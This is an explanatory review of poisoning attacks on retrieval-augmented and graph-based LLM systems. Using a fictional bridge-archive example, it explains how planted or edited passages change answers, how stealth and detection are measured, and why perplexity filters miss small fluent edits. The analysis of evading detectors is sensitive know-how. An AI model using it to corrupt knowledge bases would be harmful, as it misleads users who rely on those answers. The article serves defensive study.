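# Stealth in poisoning attacks on LLM retrieval systems: how natural the text looks and how detectable it is

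## How poisoned text reaches an answer, and who might notice it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that the system fetches in response to the question, as well as what the model learned in training. Google's AI Overviews and Bing's search both use RAG, and companies run such systems over their own files. RAG keeps answers current, but it also gives anyone who can change the documents a way to change the answers. A poisoning attack does this deliberately, by adding documents to the system's sources or editing existing ones.

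Papers often call these attacks stealthy, but the word has several meanings. Software can easily catch some planted passages that read like ordinary prose, and a clumsy passage can remain for years in a collection that nobody checks.

### From a stored document to an answer

In this fictional example, a town archive runs a RAG system over its local histories, and a visitor asks who designed the Marlow Street Bridge. One of the archive's pages correctly states that Ada Kessel designed it, but an attacker wants the system to name Tobias Renn instead.

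*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a store of documents, a retriever and a language model. Before any question arrives, the system splits the documents into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Passage length is a compromise, because long passages blur the main idea and short ones break up the meaning (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). When the visitor asks about the bridge, the retriever turns the question into a vector and picks the *k* passages closest to it. Zou and colleagues mostly used a *k* of five. Some systems then re-sort the candidates with a second, more accurate model. Finally, the language model receives the question and the top *k* passages and writes the answer.

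So the attacker's passage about Renn has to rank among the top *k* and then change the answer, usually despite genuine passages that name Kessel.

GraphRAG puts much more machinery between the documents and the answer. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, built it at Microsoft for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are, which no handful of passages can settle. It works like this:

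1. The system splits the documents into chunks of text.
2. A language model goes through each chunk and extracts the entities in it and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. From the archive's page it would extract the bridge, Ada Kessel, and the relationship "Kessel designed the bridge".
3. The system merges these extractions into one graph, with entities as nodes and relationships as edges. A relationship that turns up repeatedly gets a heavier edge. Edge and colleagues merged two mentions only when the names matched exactly, so "Ada Kessel" and "A. Kessel" would become separate nodes. (They report that the system mostly copes with such duplicates, because they tend to end up in the same group at the next step.)
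4. An algorithm groups closely connected nodes into communities, and divides those into smaller ones until no further division is possible. Kessel, the bridge and the town's works department might form one.
5. A language model writes a summary of each community. Where a large community has too much material to fit, the summaries of the smaller ones inside it stand in for the detail.
6. When a question arrives, the model drafts partial answers from batches of these summaries and scores each draft from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. The system throws out the zeros, and the model writes the final answer from the rest.

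Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), who attack GraphRAG in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, describe a shorter last step that is closer to ordinary RAG. In this step, the system selects the summaries relevant to the question and the model answers from them.

Either way, the sentence about Kessel reaches the final answer only indirectly. If someone changes the sentence to name Renn instead before the system builds the graph, the false relationship enters the graph and then a summary. A filter that looks for odd wording at question time would find none in the summary, because the system's own language model wrote it in its usual prose. To catch any odd wording in the altered sentence, the filter would have to examine the source documents before step 2.

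### Adding or editing, one answer or many

The attacker could write a new page about Renn or change the name on the existing page. Wen and colleagues emphasize this difference because earlier work on poisoning GraphRAG had only added text.

An attacker who adds a new page chooses every word, but the genuine page stays in the store and may well be retrieved alongside the planted one, contradicting it. An attacker who edits an existing page can remove the true statement, and the new wording inherits whatever trust the page had, but somebody may have kept the earlier version. Anyone can try to edit Wikipedia, whereas tampering with a company's private files probably takes an insider.

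An attacker may also want either one particular answer, such as "Tobias Renn", or an archive system that is unreliable in general, on the bridge, the mayors and the floods, no matter which wrong answers it gives. Researchers measure the first kind of attack by how often the wanted answer appears, and the second by how far accuracy falls over a set of test questions. Defenders have less to search for in the second kind, because there is no planted answer. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) limit the claims for their defence to attacks that push a particular response.

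### Who is looking

Suppose the attacker has added the new page, one paragraph of clean, dull prose stating that Tobias Renn designed the bridge. At least four observers might catch it, and each has different evidence.

A filter that scores one passage at a time has only the wording. The wording is fine, so the page passes.

A human reader can judge a text by its wording and by what they already know. Most visitors would have no reason to object to the poisoned text, but a local historian would object at once. Saying that a text "passes a human reader" therefore means little without specifying who the readers were and what they had been told to look for. Here, "surface plausibility" means how well a text, read by itself, passes for ordinary text with a filter or a human reader.

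A system that compares the retrieved passages with the answer has much more evidence to work with. If four passages name Kessel, one names Renn, and the answer is Renn, then one passage out of five determined the answer. Choudhary and colleagues argue that such disproportionate influence is almost unavoidable when the attacker controls only a minority of the passages, since those few must influence the answer more than the rest do in order to override them. Using this influence to find a poisoned passage is called influence-based detection. *InceptionRAG* (2026) tests its attack against five related defences. One measures how unevenly the model's attention falls across the passages, and another measures how heavily a passage overlaps with the question. The others look for contradictions between passages, for passages that resemble one another too closely, or for passages that contributed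 to a harmful answer.

Poisoned documents that each look harmless can still be detected by their resemblance to one another. *CamoDocs* (2026) normally planted ten documents per question. When it planted 25, they formed a dense cluster that a defence called TrustRAG could pick out. Only 48 percent of them survived its filtering, and the attack succeeded on 19 percent of questions.

The last observer is whoever keeps the edit history, who need not judge the prose. The history might show that an account with no other contributions added the Renn page last Tuesday or, if the attacker edited an existing page, that someone replaced "Ada Kessel" with "Tobias Renn" and changed nothing else. A text's provenance is the record of where it came from and who changed it.

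Whether the Renn page is stealthy therefore depends on who is checking it. A filter that examines one passage at a time is very unlikely to catch a two-word edit in fluent prose, but whoever keeps the page's edit history can easily see the change. Choudhary and colleagues build this dependence on the observer into their definition of stealth, which they frame as a guessing game between an attacker and a defender.

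### Counting successes and catches

The archive example can also illustrate the standard measures. Suppose the attacker targets 20 questions. Separately, suppose the store contains 10,000 passages, ten of them poisoned, and a filter flags nine of the poisoned passages and about 500 clean ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of targeted questions for which the poisoned passage is among those retrieved | 18 of 20, or 90% |
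| Attack success rate | Share of targeted questions for which the attack gets the outcome it aims at | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Modification ratio | Changed words divided by all words in the source | 6 of 12,000, or 0.05% |
| Recall | Share of poisoned texts that the filter flags | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean texts that the filter wrongly flags | about 500 of 9,990, or 5% |
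| Precision | Share of flagged texts that really are poisoned | 9 of about 509, or 1.8% |

The gap between the first two rows can be very large. As a baseline, Zou and colleagues planted passages containing only the target question. On Natural Questions, a set of test questions paired with a store of Wikipedia passages, the retriever returned all five planted copies every time, but the answer changed as intended for only 3 percent of questions because the passages contained no answer for the model to use.

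An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's target answer appeared anywhere in the output. If the target were "Tobias Renn", the output "Tobias Renn did not design the bridge" would count, even though it rejects that answer. The success rates under this rule mostly came within about five percentage points of those from human judgement, so the rule seems adequate for short factual answers.

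The modification ratio should be reported with its denominator. Six changed words are 0.05 percent of a 12,000-word collection but 1.5 percent of the 400-word page that contains them. Someone comparing two versions of that page sees six changed words whichever ratio is reported.

Precision is the measure most likely to mislead. The filter in the table catches nine poisoned passages in ten, yet more than 98 percent of its alarms are false because clean text is so much more common. On a test set of 300 poisoned and 300 clean passages, the same filter's precision would be about 95 percent. Real stores are closer to the table's example. The Natural Questions store has 2,681,468 passages, so a 5 percent false-positive rate would flag about 134,000 clean passages. A filter that examines only the five passages retrieved for each question would raise about one false alarm every four questions. Here,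 detectability always means how often a stated defence catches the poisoned text at a stated false-positive rate.

A detector usually gives each text a score, and someone must choose the cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned text a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank clean text as more suspicious.

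Papers name some metrics in confusing ways. Zou and colleagues use precision and recall to measure retrieval. Precision is the share of retrieved texts that were planted, and recall is the share of planted texts that were retrieved, so high scores are good for the attacker. Some papers on retrievers use "attack success rate" for what the table calls the hit rate.

### Perplexity

The most common score for a single passage is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Fluent text scores low. For a text of *n* words, *Confundo* (2026) uses this quantity:

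$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the words before it. If the model gives the four words of "Renn designed the bridge" probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, their natural logarithms are −4.61, −2.30, −0.69 and −1.61. These add up to −9.21 and average −2.30, so the perplexity is the exponential of 2.30, which is 10. The model was roughly as uncertain at each word as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Scrambling the sentence into "bridge Renn the designed" might change the probabilities to 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.001. The perplexity would then rise to about 316, and a filter with a cut-off of 100 would catch the sentence.

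Replacing Renn's name with Kessel's in the original sentence, though, barely changes its perplexity. If neither engineer appears in the model's training data and the model gives both names the same probability, the true and false sentences both score 10, so perplexity can't help identify which one is true.

Perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text, so figures from papers that used different scorers are not comparable. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports perplexity for its planted documents under two scoring models, GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B.

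Comparing mean perplexities can also be misleading about how well perplexity separates planted passages from clean ones. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), perplexity was barely better than guessing on Natural Questions, with an AUC of 0.548, even though clean passages had a mean of 29.0 and planted ones a mean of 12.2. The clean passages had a standard deviation of 101, so a few passages with very high perplexity probably raised the mean while most were in the same range as the planted text. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several documents, the AUC was higher, at 0.760, although the two means were almost identical (13.3 and 13.1).

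### From gibberish to fluent prose

Perplexity became the standard test because early attacks used unnatural text. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, made short passages that a retriever would return for a wide range of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. One of them begins "oblast exceed continuity improvement scenes". With ten such passages in the Natural Questions store, Contriever, the most vulnerable retriever they tried, returned at least one in the top 20 for 98 percent of test questions. This hit rate measures only retrieval. When Zou and colleagues later tried passages of this kind on complete RAG systems, the answer the attacker wanted appeared for 1 to 3 percent of questions.

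The passages were also very easy to catch. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, already an old and small model by then, could separate them from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. Their second defence ignored wording and instead capped vector length, because the passages had abnormally long vectors. This cut the hit rate from 99.4 to 0.6 percent and lowered ordinary retrieval accuracy from 56.7 to 53.4 percent. They warned that later attackers might write fluent passages.

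PoisonedRAG did so the following year by having GPT-4 write the false claims. With five planted texts per question, Zou and colleagues got the answer they wanted for 97 percent of their Natural Questions targets. They then tested perplexity as a defence and found that any cut-off strict enough to catch most of the planted text also flagged a large share of the clean text. The finding is plausible, but it is unclear what computed the perplexity scores. The paper names cl100k_base as the model, but that is OpenAI's scheme for splitting text into tokens and assigns no probabilities. Mu and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG's text as less fluent than that of later attacks, because it joins two separately made pieces.

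Later work has superseded both attacks. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) repeated the gibberish attack on newer retrievers. With 50 passages, the attack still reached the top 20 for 94.8 percent of Natural Questions queries on Contriever, but for only 0 to 20.7 percent on six retrievers built from large language models. The attack was more successful on HotpotQA, where it reached 43.8 percent on one of the six. Passages made for one retriever succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on another.

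*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. PoisonedRAG's headline result fits this description. The attacker planted five passages, the system retrieved five, and nearly all of those retrieved were planted, so the model had almost no genuine text to weigh against them. More recent attacks try to succeed with fewer planted texts.

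Testing for fluency has worked no better. Perplexity still exposes gibberish, as *MIRAGE* (2025) confirms, but text written by a language model often has lower perplexity than genuine text. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) found that perplexity separated such poison from clean text with an AUC below 0.5. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) compared 300 planted snippets with 300 genuine online posts of similar length. The planted snippets had consistently lower perplexity, so a filter set to remove high-perplexity text would have removed genuine posts and kept the planted ones.

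Defenders can instead reverse the filter and flag text with suspiciously low perplexity. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested this on planted news articles, which had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for real news. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, the reversed filter caught every article that the model had written at its default settings, or 92 percent of them when a different model did the scoring. It did much worse against an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. The reversed filter also would not suit every collection. On a set of financial questions, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* found that flagging low perplexity would penalise the most reliable genuine passages.

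## Changing a few dozen words in a source that becomes a graph

Wen and colleagues attacked GraphRAG only by editing existing documents. Stealth was not an explicit goal, but they argue that the attack is stealthy because it changes so few words, and they report that three detectors missed nearly all of the edits.

One attack is targeted and is meant to change the answer to a single chosen question. The other is universal and makes the system worse at answering questions in general.

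### Why a small edit spreads

In ordinary RAG, an altered passage matters only when the retriever returns it, but GraphRAG combines all passages into a graph that it uses for many answers. If the town archive mentions Ada Kessel on dozens of pages, her node has edges to several bridges, the works department and the mayor who hired her, and the community summary draws on all of these. A false claim about Kessel on one page can enter that summary and then affect answers about any of these subjects.

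The targeted attack exploits this by using a language model to rewrite a few passages about a well-connected entity relevant to the question. The model changes facts or tone but keeps the style.

The universal attack mostly keeps the facts and weakens the references that link sentences. Suppose a page reads, "Ada Kessel trained in Leeds. She designed the Marlow Street Bridge." The model that extracts the graph has to identify "She" as Kessel to connect her with the bridge. If an edit replaces "She" with "The engineer", a human reader will probably still understand, but the model may create a separate node called "the engineer" and attach the bridge to that. The graph then has no path from the bridge to Leeds, and the system will probably fail to answer a question about where the bridge's designer trained.

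Ordinary writing does the same kind of damage without any attacker, because facts connect only where the names match exactly. *Data Overdose?* (2025) notes that the graph of even a short text often splits into several unconnected clusters. Rajah's *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes an open-source GraphRAG engine built partly to fix this. Without such fixes, even pronouns and phrases like "his father" become separate nodes. The engine rejects pronouns as names and merges known variants of a name into a single node. This might well weaken the universal attack, but Rajah aimed to build a better graph and did not test the engine against poisoning.

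Wen and colleagues assume that neither attacker can access the victim's graph. The universal attacker needs only the text, but the targeted attacker has to know which entities are well connected. The targeted attacker would presumably build a graph from a copy of the source and hope the victim's graph resembles it.

### How often the attacks worked

Wen and colleagues ran both attacks on Microsoft's GraphRAG, with GPT-4o-mini building the graph. For each text, GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 questions that required information from several sections, and people checked them. A language model then judged whether each answer was the one the attacker wanted. The targeted attack gave these results:

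| Text | Stated total words | Fewest words changed | Average words changed | Average as share of total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 94,496 | 48 | 155 | 0.16% | 93.1% |
| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 40,223 | 76 | 325 | 0.81% | 89.5% |
| Wikipedia on the Japanese asset price bubble | 44,445 | 113 | 334 | 0.75% | 91.2% |

The headline figure of 93.1 percent is the highest of the three, which average 91.3 percent. Planted texts in the style of PoisonedRAG averaged 70.4 percent on the same material. A crude version that dropped emotionally charged words into the text averaged 16.1 percent.

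The number of questions used to calculate each rate is unclear. 27 successes out of 29 gives 93.1 percent, but no whole number of successes out of 20 to 30 questions gives 89.5 or 91.2 percent. Those two rates may be averages over several runs, or the number of targeted questions may have been different.

The success rate rose from 55.8 percent when the attacker rewrote one passage to 81.3 percent with two and 91.2 percent with three, then levelled off. An attacker who rewrites only one passage therefore has a success rate about 35 percentage points lower than one who rewrites three.

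The universal attack cut accuracy from 95 to 50 percent on Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90 to 45 percent on LightRAG, another open-source system that answers partly from a graph. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms, ignoring how the sentences referred to one another. That left accuracy at 85 percent on both systems.

Here the universal attacker seems to lose no effectiveness by being stealthy. Very small edits brought accuracy down to 50 percent, and larger ones raised the text's perplexity considerably without lowering accuracy further.

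All of these accuracy figures come from a small test. The reported accuracies for the universal attack are all multiples of five points, which fits a set of 20 questions. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* at 0.5, this comes to about 22 percentage points either way for 20 questions and 18 for 30. The true accuracy under attack could therefore be anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 percent. The drop itself is much harder to attribute to chance. On the same 20 questions, a drop from 95 to 50 percent means going from 19 right answers to 10. If exactly nine answers changed and each was equally likely to change for better or worse, all nine would change in the same direction about once in 256 tries.

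The system had to build a new graph from the edited text, which adds another source of chance to this comparison. Rajah ran the same configuration three times on 20 items from a benchmark of long chat histories, and it scored 75, 70 and 60 percent. Only the graphs differed, because the engine rebuilt them each time. When the graphs stayed fixed, the results agreed in all 80 comparisons.

The universal attack's 45-point drop is three times as large as that range. The synonym edits also required a new graph, yet they lowered accuracy by only 10 points on one system and 5 on the other. So the attack itself, rather than chance variation between graphs, probably caused most of the damage. However, Rajah's engine built a separate graph for each item, so chance variation partly cancels out across items. Wen and colleagues used one graph per text for all their questions, so one bad extraction could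 affect several answers.

The smaller differences are weak evidence. Synonyms lowered the score of Microsoft's GraphRAG by 10 points, which is two questions out of 20. Rajah estimates that a difference of about this size needs 100 to 200 items to show up clearly, even when every version of the system reads the same graph.

### What the modification ratio leaves out

In their list of contributions, Wen and colleagues put the 93.1 percent success rate next to a change of 48 words out of 94,496. The success rate covers all the targeted questions on *The Little Prince*, but 48 words is the smallest edit among them. The average edit was 155 words. On the financial crisis page, the average was 325 words and the smallest was 76.

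The word counts also appear to apply to one question at a time. If so, an attacker who wanted 20 wrong answers from *The Little Prince* might have to change about 3,100 words, unless the edits overlapped.

The denominator looks wrong as well. English translations of *The Little Prince* run to roughly 17,000 words, so 94,496 is probably the number of characters. With 17,000 words as the total, the smallest targeted edit changed about 0.3 percent of the words and the average one about 0.9 percent. If the other totals are also characters, with about the same number per word, the average edit to the financial crisis page changed about 4.5 percent of it. The universal attack changed 32 words of *The Little Prince* and 60 of the Wikipedia page on the Russo-Ukrainian War. On the same assumption, those edits changed about 0.2 percent of each text, not the stated 0.03 and 0.045 percent. All these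 edits are still small, but they are several times larger than the published ratios suggest.

Even a correct ratio depends heavily on its denominator. Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, used a different kind of attack that directly changed the finished graph's edges, summaries or ranking scores. On questions from HotpotQA, they made 300 changes to Microsoft's GraphRAG, or 4.74 percent of the structures they counted, and 330 changes to HippoRAG2, or 0.075 percent. The second ratio was 63 times smaller because HippoRAG2 had 440,020 structures and Microsoft's system had 6,328.

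The share of words changed across the whole source also doesn't show where the changes are. The targeted attack reached its plateau with three rewritten passages. If that was typical, each passage contained about 50 to 110 changed words on average, depending on the text. Someone comparing one of those passages with the original would see a substantial rewrite. The number of altered passages and the share of words changed in the most altered one would be better measures of how visible an edit is than the share changed across the corpus.

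### What the detectors had to work with

Wen and colleagues report their detection results as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect detector. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if a detector catches most of the poisoned passages and raises few false alarms.

| Detector | Evidence it used | F1, targeted attack | F1, universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
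| Perplexity filter | The passage, scored by GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Prompted language model | The passage, with a few labelled examples | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Similarity check | The passage and its original version | not tested | 0.07 |

These are very low scores. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a perplexity filter is badly suited to small edits in any case, since it averages over the whole passage. Take a 400-word passage with a perplexity of 20, and suppose that an edit makes three of its words a hundred times less likely. Leaving aside any effect on later words, the perplexity becomes

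$$20 \times \exp\left(\frac{3\ln 100}{400}\right) \approx 20.7$$

No practical cut-off would separate 20.7 from 20. An edit with three jarring words could pass this filter, so passing it is poor evidence that an edit reads naturally.

The prompted model had a better chance of detecting the poisoned text because the sources are famous, and a model trained on them could in principle have recognized a false statement about the financial crisis. It caught 12 percent of the passages from the targeted attack and 10 percent from the universal one. With a company's private files, it would have had even less information to check the passages against.

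The similarity check is the strangest of the three because it needs the original text. It measures how close the edited passage is in meaning to the original, and the universal attack tries to preserve that meaning. A defender who has both versions could instead use ordinary document-comparison software to find every changed word. Wen and colleagues did not try this.

The published scores also omit the false-positive rate, so they do not establish detectability in the sense used here. The perplexity filter had a recall of 0.06 on the targeted attack, which a filter that flagged 6 percent of all passages at random would match on average. A different cut-off might have changed the result, and Wen and colleagues do not report an AUC. They also did not run a test with human readers.

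Later papers have mostly repeated the claim of stealth. *Making Theft Useless* (2026), which is about protecting graphs from theft, describes the targeted attack as evading existing defences. Park and colleagues describe both attacks but do not run them. There seems to be no independent replication.

Park and colleagues' stealth result has a similar weakness. They report that a perplexity filter missed at least 99.5 percent of their changes. But in all four configurations they report, the attack altered edges or numerical scores, so a filter that looks for odd prose had little or nothing to check.

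### A quiet edit can look loud in the graph

The universal attack barely touches the text, but the graph that comes out afterwards is very different. Wen and colleagues measured the difference with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical graphs score 1, and graphs with nothing in common score 0. For the page on the Russo-Ukrainian War, the clean graph had 379 edges and the graph from the edited text had 390. The share of edges that survived implies that 105 appeared in both, so the score is 105 / (379 + 390 − 105), or 0.16.

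| System and text | Edges before | Edges after | Edges in both | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, Russo-Ukrainian War | 379 | 390 | 105 | 0.16 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 119 | 121 | 42 | 0.21 |
| LightRAG, Russo-Ukrainian War | 388 | 378 | 56 | 0.08 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 175 | 167 | 41 | 0.14 |

A defender might detect the attack by keeping the old graph, comparing each new one with it, and investigating whenever the overlap dropped. This could reveal the attack even though the changes to the text are very hard to notice.

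But the figures are suspiciously large. In the first row, 60 changed words would have removed 274 edges, more than four per word. The number of nodes fell in all four graphs, for instance from 347 to 327 in the first row, even though Wen and colleagues explain the damage by entities splitting, so that nodes "proliferate". Vague references may have led the model to drop some entities, which would also do harm, but that isn't the mechanism the paper describes.

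A good part of the change is likely unrelated to the edit, because language models do not extract the same graph every time, even from the same text. Isolating the attack's contribution would require building several graphs from the clean text and measuring how much they differ from one another. Wen and colleagues do not report such a control.

The closest available substitute comes from Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025), in *ATOM*. They extracted facts from the same news paragraphs three times, with the same model and instructions, and with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, set to zero. The second and third runs had average overlaps of only 0.21 and 0.22 with the first. If two runs produce equally many facts, an overlap of 0.21 means that they share about 35 percent of them. When they first broke the paragraphs into single-fact sentences, the overlap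 rose to between 0.53 and 0.55.

An overlap of 0.16 after an attack looks unremarkable next to 0.21, but the comparison is rough. Each item in *ATOM* consists of two entities, the relationship between them, a start time and an end time, and a difference in any of the five can prevent a match. Plain edges have fewer parts that can differ, so clean GraphRAG graphs would probably overlap by more than 0.21. Some extraction tasks are also much more stable. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), three extractions from the same written reasoning overlapped by 0.79 for one model's reasoning and 0.89 for another's, though each extraction yielded only about 25 claims.

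The way names are matched can also exaggerate the change. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) compared repeated runs that extracted facts from a language model's memory. Of 1,060 entities that seemed to occur only in the first run, 152 had a near-identical counterpart in the second, sometimes a king's name spelled differently. If Wen and colleagues counted only exact matches, some of their lost nodes may still be present under slightly different names.

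What the graph overlap of 0.16 means depends on how much clean rebuilds of the same page overlap. If they overlap by about 0.8, the attack rewrote most of the graph and a simple comparison would expose it. If they overlap by about 0.2, the comparison would flag either every rebuild or none, depending on the defender's cut-off. The attack could still do serious damage in the second case, since a few broken links in the right places may matter more than hundreds of harmless changes. The 45-point fall in accuracy suggests that something important did break. The synonym edits also required a new graph, so their overlap could have helped show which case applies, but the paper reports only their effect on accuracy.

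A defender who wants to use graph overlap would therefore have to measure the ordinary variation first. *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (2026) recommends repeating the whole indexing process several times to measure it, though the paper is about reliability, not attacks. This is necessary even with the temperature set to zero, since repeated runs at a fixed temperature in *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) still produced different numbers of entities.

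The baseline would also go out of date whenever the defender changed the extraction model. *VersionRAG* (2025) reports that the number of relationships GraphRAG extracted from the same documents ranged from 24,538 with Llama 3 8B to 39,438 with DeepSeek-R1 70B.

A system could reduce the noise with less computation by re-extracting only the edited passages and keeping the old results for the rest. Rajah's engine stores a hash of each passage, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and a system could use such hashes to find the edits. Any difference in the extracted edges would then come from a handful of known passages. The defender could extract the old and new versions of each one several times to see whether the difference persists.

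### Comparing versions of the source

By that point the defender already knows which passages changed. Comparing versions is the most direct defence against either attack, and it does not depend on how fluent the text is or how large the edit is.

Wen and colleagues give minor changes to Wikipedia as an example of the threat. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its pages and shows exactly what each edit changed, so evidence of tampering is unusually easy to get there. The experiments fed edited text straight into the graph-building system, so they did not test how long the same edits would survive on the live site.

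Detecting an edit does not by itself show that it is an attack. Suppose the town archive's staff make honest changes to 200 passages in a month, and an attacker rewrites three more. The comparison flags all 203 passages, so its recall is perfect but its precision is about 1.5 percent. Even so, a reviewer has 203 short changes to read instead of 10,000 passages, and can see the old wording beside the new.

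The reviewer would probably catch the targeted attack more often than the universal one. Replacing "Ada Kessel" with "Tobias Renn" changes a fact that someone can check, while replacing "She" with "The engineer" looks like routine copy-editing, which a busy reviewer might approve. If re-extraction repeatedly moves the bridge from Kessel's node to a new node called "the engineer", the system could flag the edit because a trivial change of wording has had an unusually large effect on the graph. A legitimate new paragraph would tend to add edges and leave most of the old ones in place. This check would need testing, including against an attacker who hides the edit inside a long and otherwise legitimate revision.

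Version comparison needs an earlier copy that the defender trusts, so it cannot detect poisoning that was already in the source when the system first read it. Many web pages also change without leaving a public history, and an insider with enough access might alter the stored copy as well as the live one.

Tracking versions inside a retrieval system is at least practical. *VersionRAG* represents versions and the changes between them in a graph, so users can ask what changed. Its best configuration scored 70 percent on questions about changes and 100 percent on questions about versions. It was not designed for security, and the quality of an automatic description of a change depends on the model that writes it. A plain word-by-word comparison does not need a model.

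### Checks after the graph exists

The comparison has to happen before the system builds the graph, as an experiment on building regulations illustrates. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) listed official UK documents with their hashes. When a question arrived, a filter withheld passages from any document not on the list. In the main configuration, the filter did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean questions.

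However, the filter missed text that LightRAG had already copied into the graph's descriptions of entities and relationships. To see what honest users would lose, He left a genuine amendment off the list. They lost almost nothing, because the amendment's wording still got through in those descriptions. It reached the answering model that way in 14 of the 16 cases He could measure. The descriptions do not record which document they came from, so the filter could not tell which ones to remove.

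He's attacks added text rather than editing existing pages, but an edited sentence could reach the graph by the same route. Removing the poisoned page from the list after the graph is built would leave its claims in the descriptions. He recommends admitting documents to the index only through an authenticated, logged process, and calls for systems that check which version of a document they are relying on. Rajah's engine also keeps better records than LightRAG's graph did. It lists the passages that contributed to each relationship, so a defender who finds a bad passage can trace which relationships drew on it.

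Tracing would not help against an attacker who alters the finished graph, as Park and colleagues did. Their attack assumes write access to the graph's database, a much stronger assumption than being able to edit a Wikipedia page. But it leaves every source document unchanged, so comparing document versions would not reveal the attack. A defender would also have to protect the graph's summaries, edges and scores, and Park and colleagues point out that current systems do not validate these when answering questions.

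Another approach is to train the answering model to answer correctly despite errors in the graph. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *DMI-RAG*, trained a model on graphs with false edges added, true edges deleted and relationships altered. With 30 percent of the edges corrupted, the model's exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 46.2 to 39.8 percent, a relative drop of 13.9 percent. The best earlier method fell from 43.1 to 30.2 percent, a relative drop of 29.9 percent. At 10 percent corruption, the drops were 4.2 and 12.3 percent.

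This defence does not try to detect the edits, so their stealth makes no difference to it. Whether its results apply to the universal attack depends on how much of the damage the edits caused, which can't be known without the missing control. Fei and colleagues corrupted at most 30 percent of the edges, and did so directly rather than by editing text. After Wen and colleagues edited the text of the Russo-Ukrainian War page, 72 percent of the original edges were gone. If the edits caused most of that loss, the attack does far more damage than the defence was tested against. If most of the loss was ordinary variation, the damage from the edits might fall within the range that Fei and colleagues tested.

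## Adding false relations to a graph in fluent prose

An attacker who adds a page to the archive instead of editing one leaves the true statement about Ada Kessel in place, so the new page has to add a competing claim to the graph and get the system to use that claim instead of the true one. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests one such attack, GRAGPoison, in which the attacker can only add text and sees neither the documents nor the graph. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a second attack, also called KEPo, and reruns GRAGPoison with a stricter definition of success.

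In both attacks, a language model writes the planted text, so it reads fluently. A defender may learn more from how much of this text there is and where it came from than from how well it reads.

### Why a graph resists a planted answer

Liang and colleagues first ran PoisonedRAG, planting five short texts per question that each stated a wrong answer outright. They used four sets of about 300 questions, and most of the questions required the system to link two facts. One set came from MuSiQue, a public collection of such questions. The last column shows the results for GRAGPoison on the same questions.

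| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on Microsoft's GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on Microsoft's GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

Suppose a visitor asks where the designer of the Marlow Street Bridge trained. To answer, the system needs to know that Kessel designed the bridge and that Kessel trained in Leeds. A PoisonedRAG text would say that the bridge's designer trained in Bristol. Ordinary RAG is very likely to retrieve this text because it closely resembles the question.

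In GraphRAG, a model first extracts a graph from the text, and it may leave out the false claim. Liang and colleagues say the model tends to keep the accurate version when it reads true and false text together. If the claim enters the graph, it still has to be retrieved, and the system favours relations between well-connected entities. Bristol, which no other page mentions, has only one edge in the archive's graph, while Leeds may have dozens.

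The 31-point fall on MuSiQue probably overstates this resistance, though. Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, even on questions the system would have got wrong without the attack. If GraphRAG is better than ordinary RAG at linking facts, as it is supposed to be, some of the fall reflects fewer ordinary mistakes.

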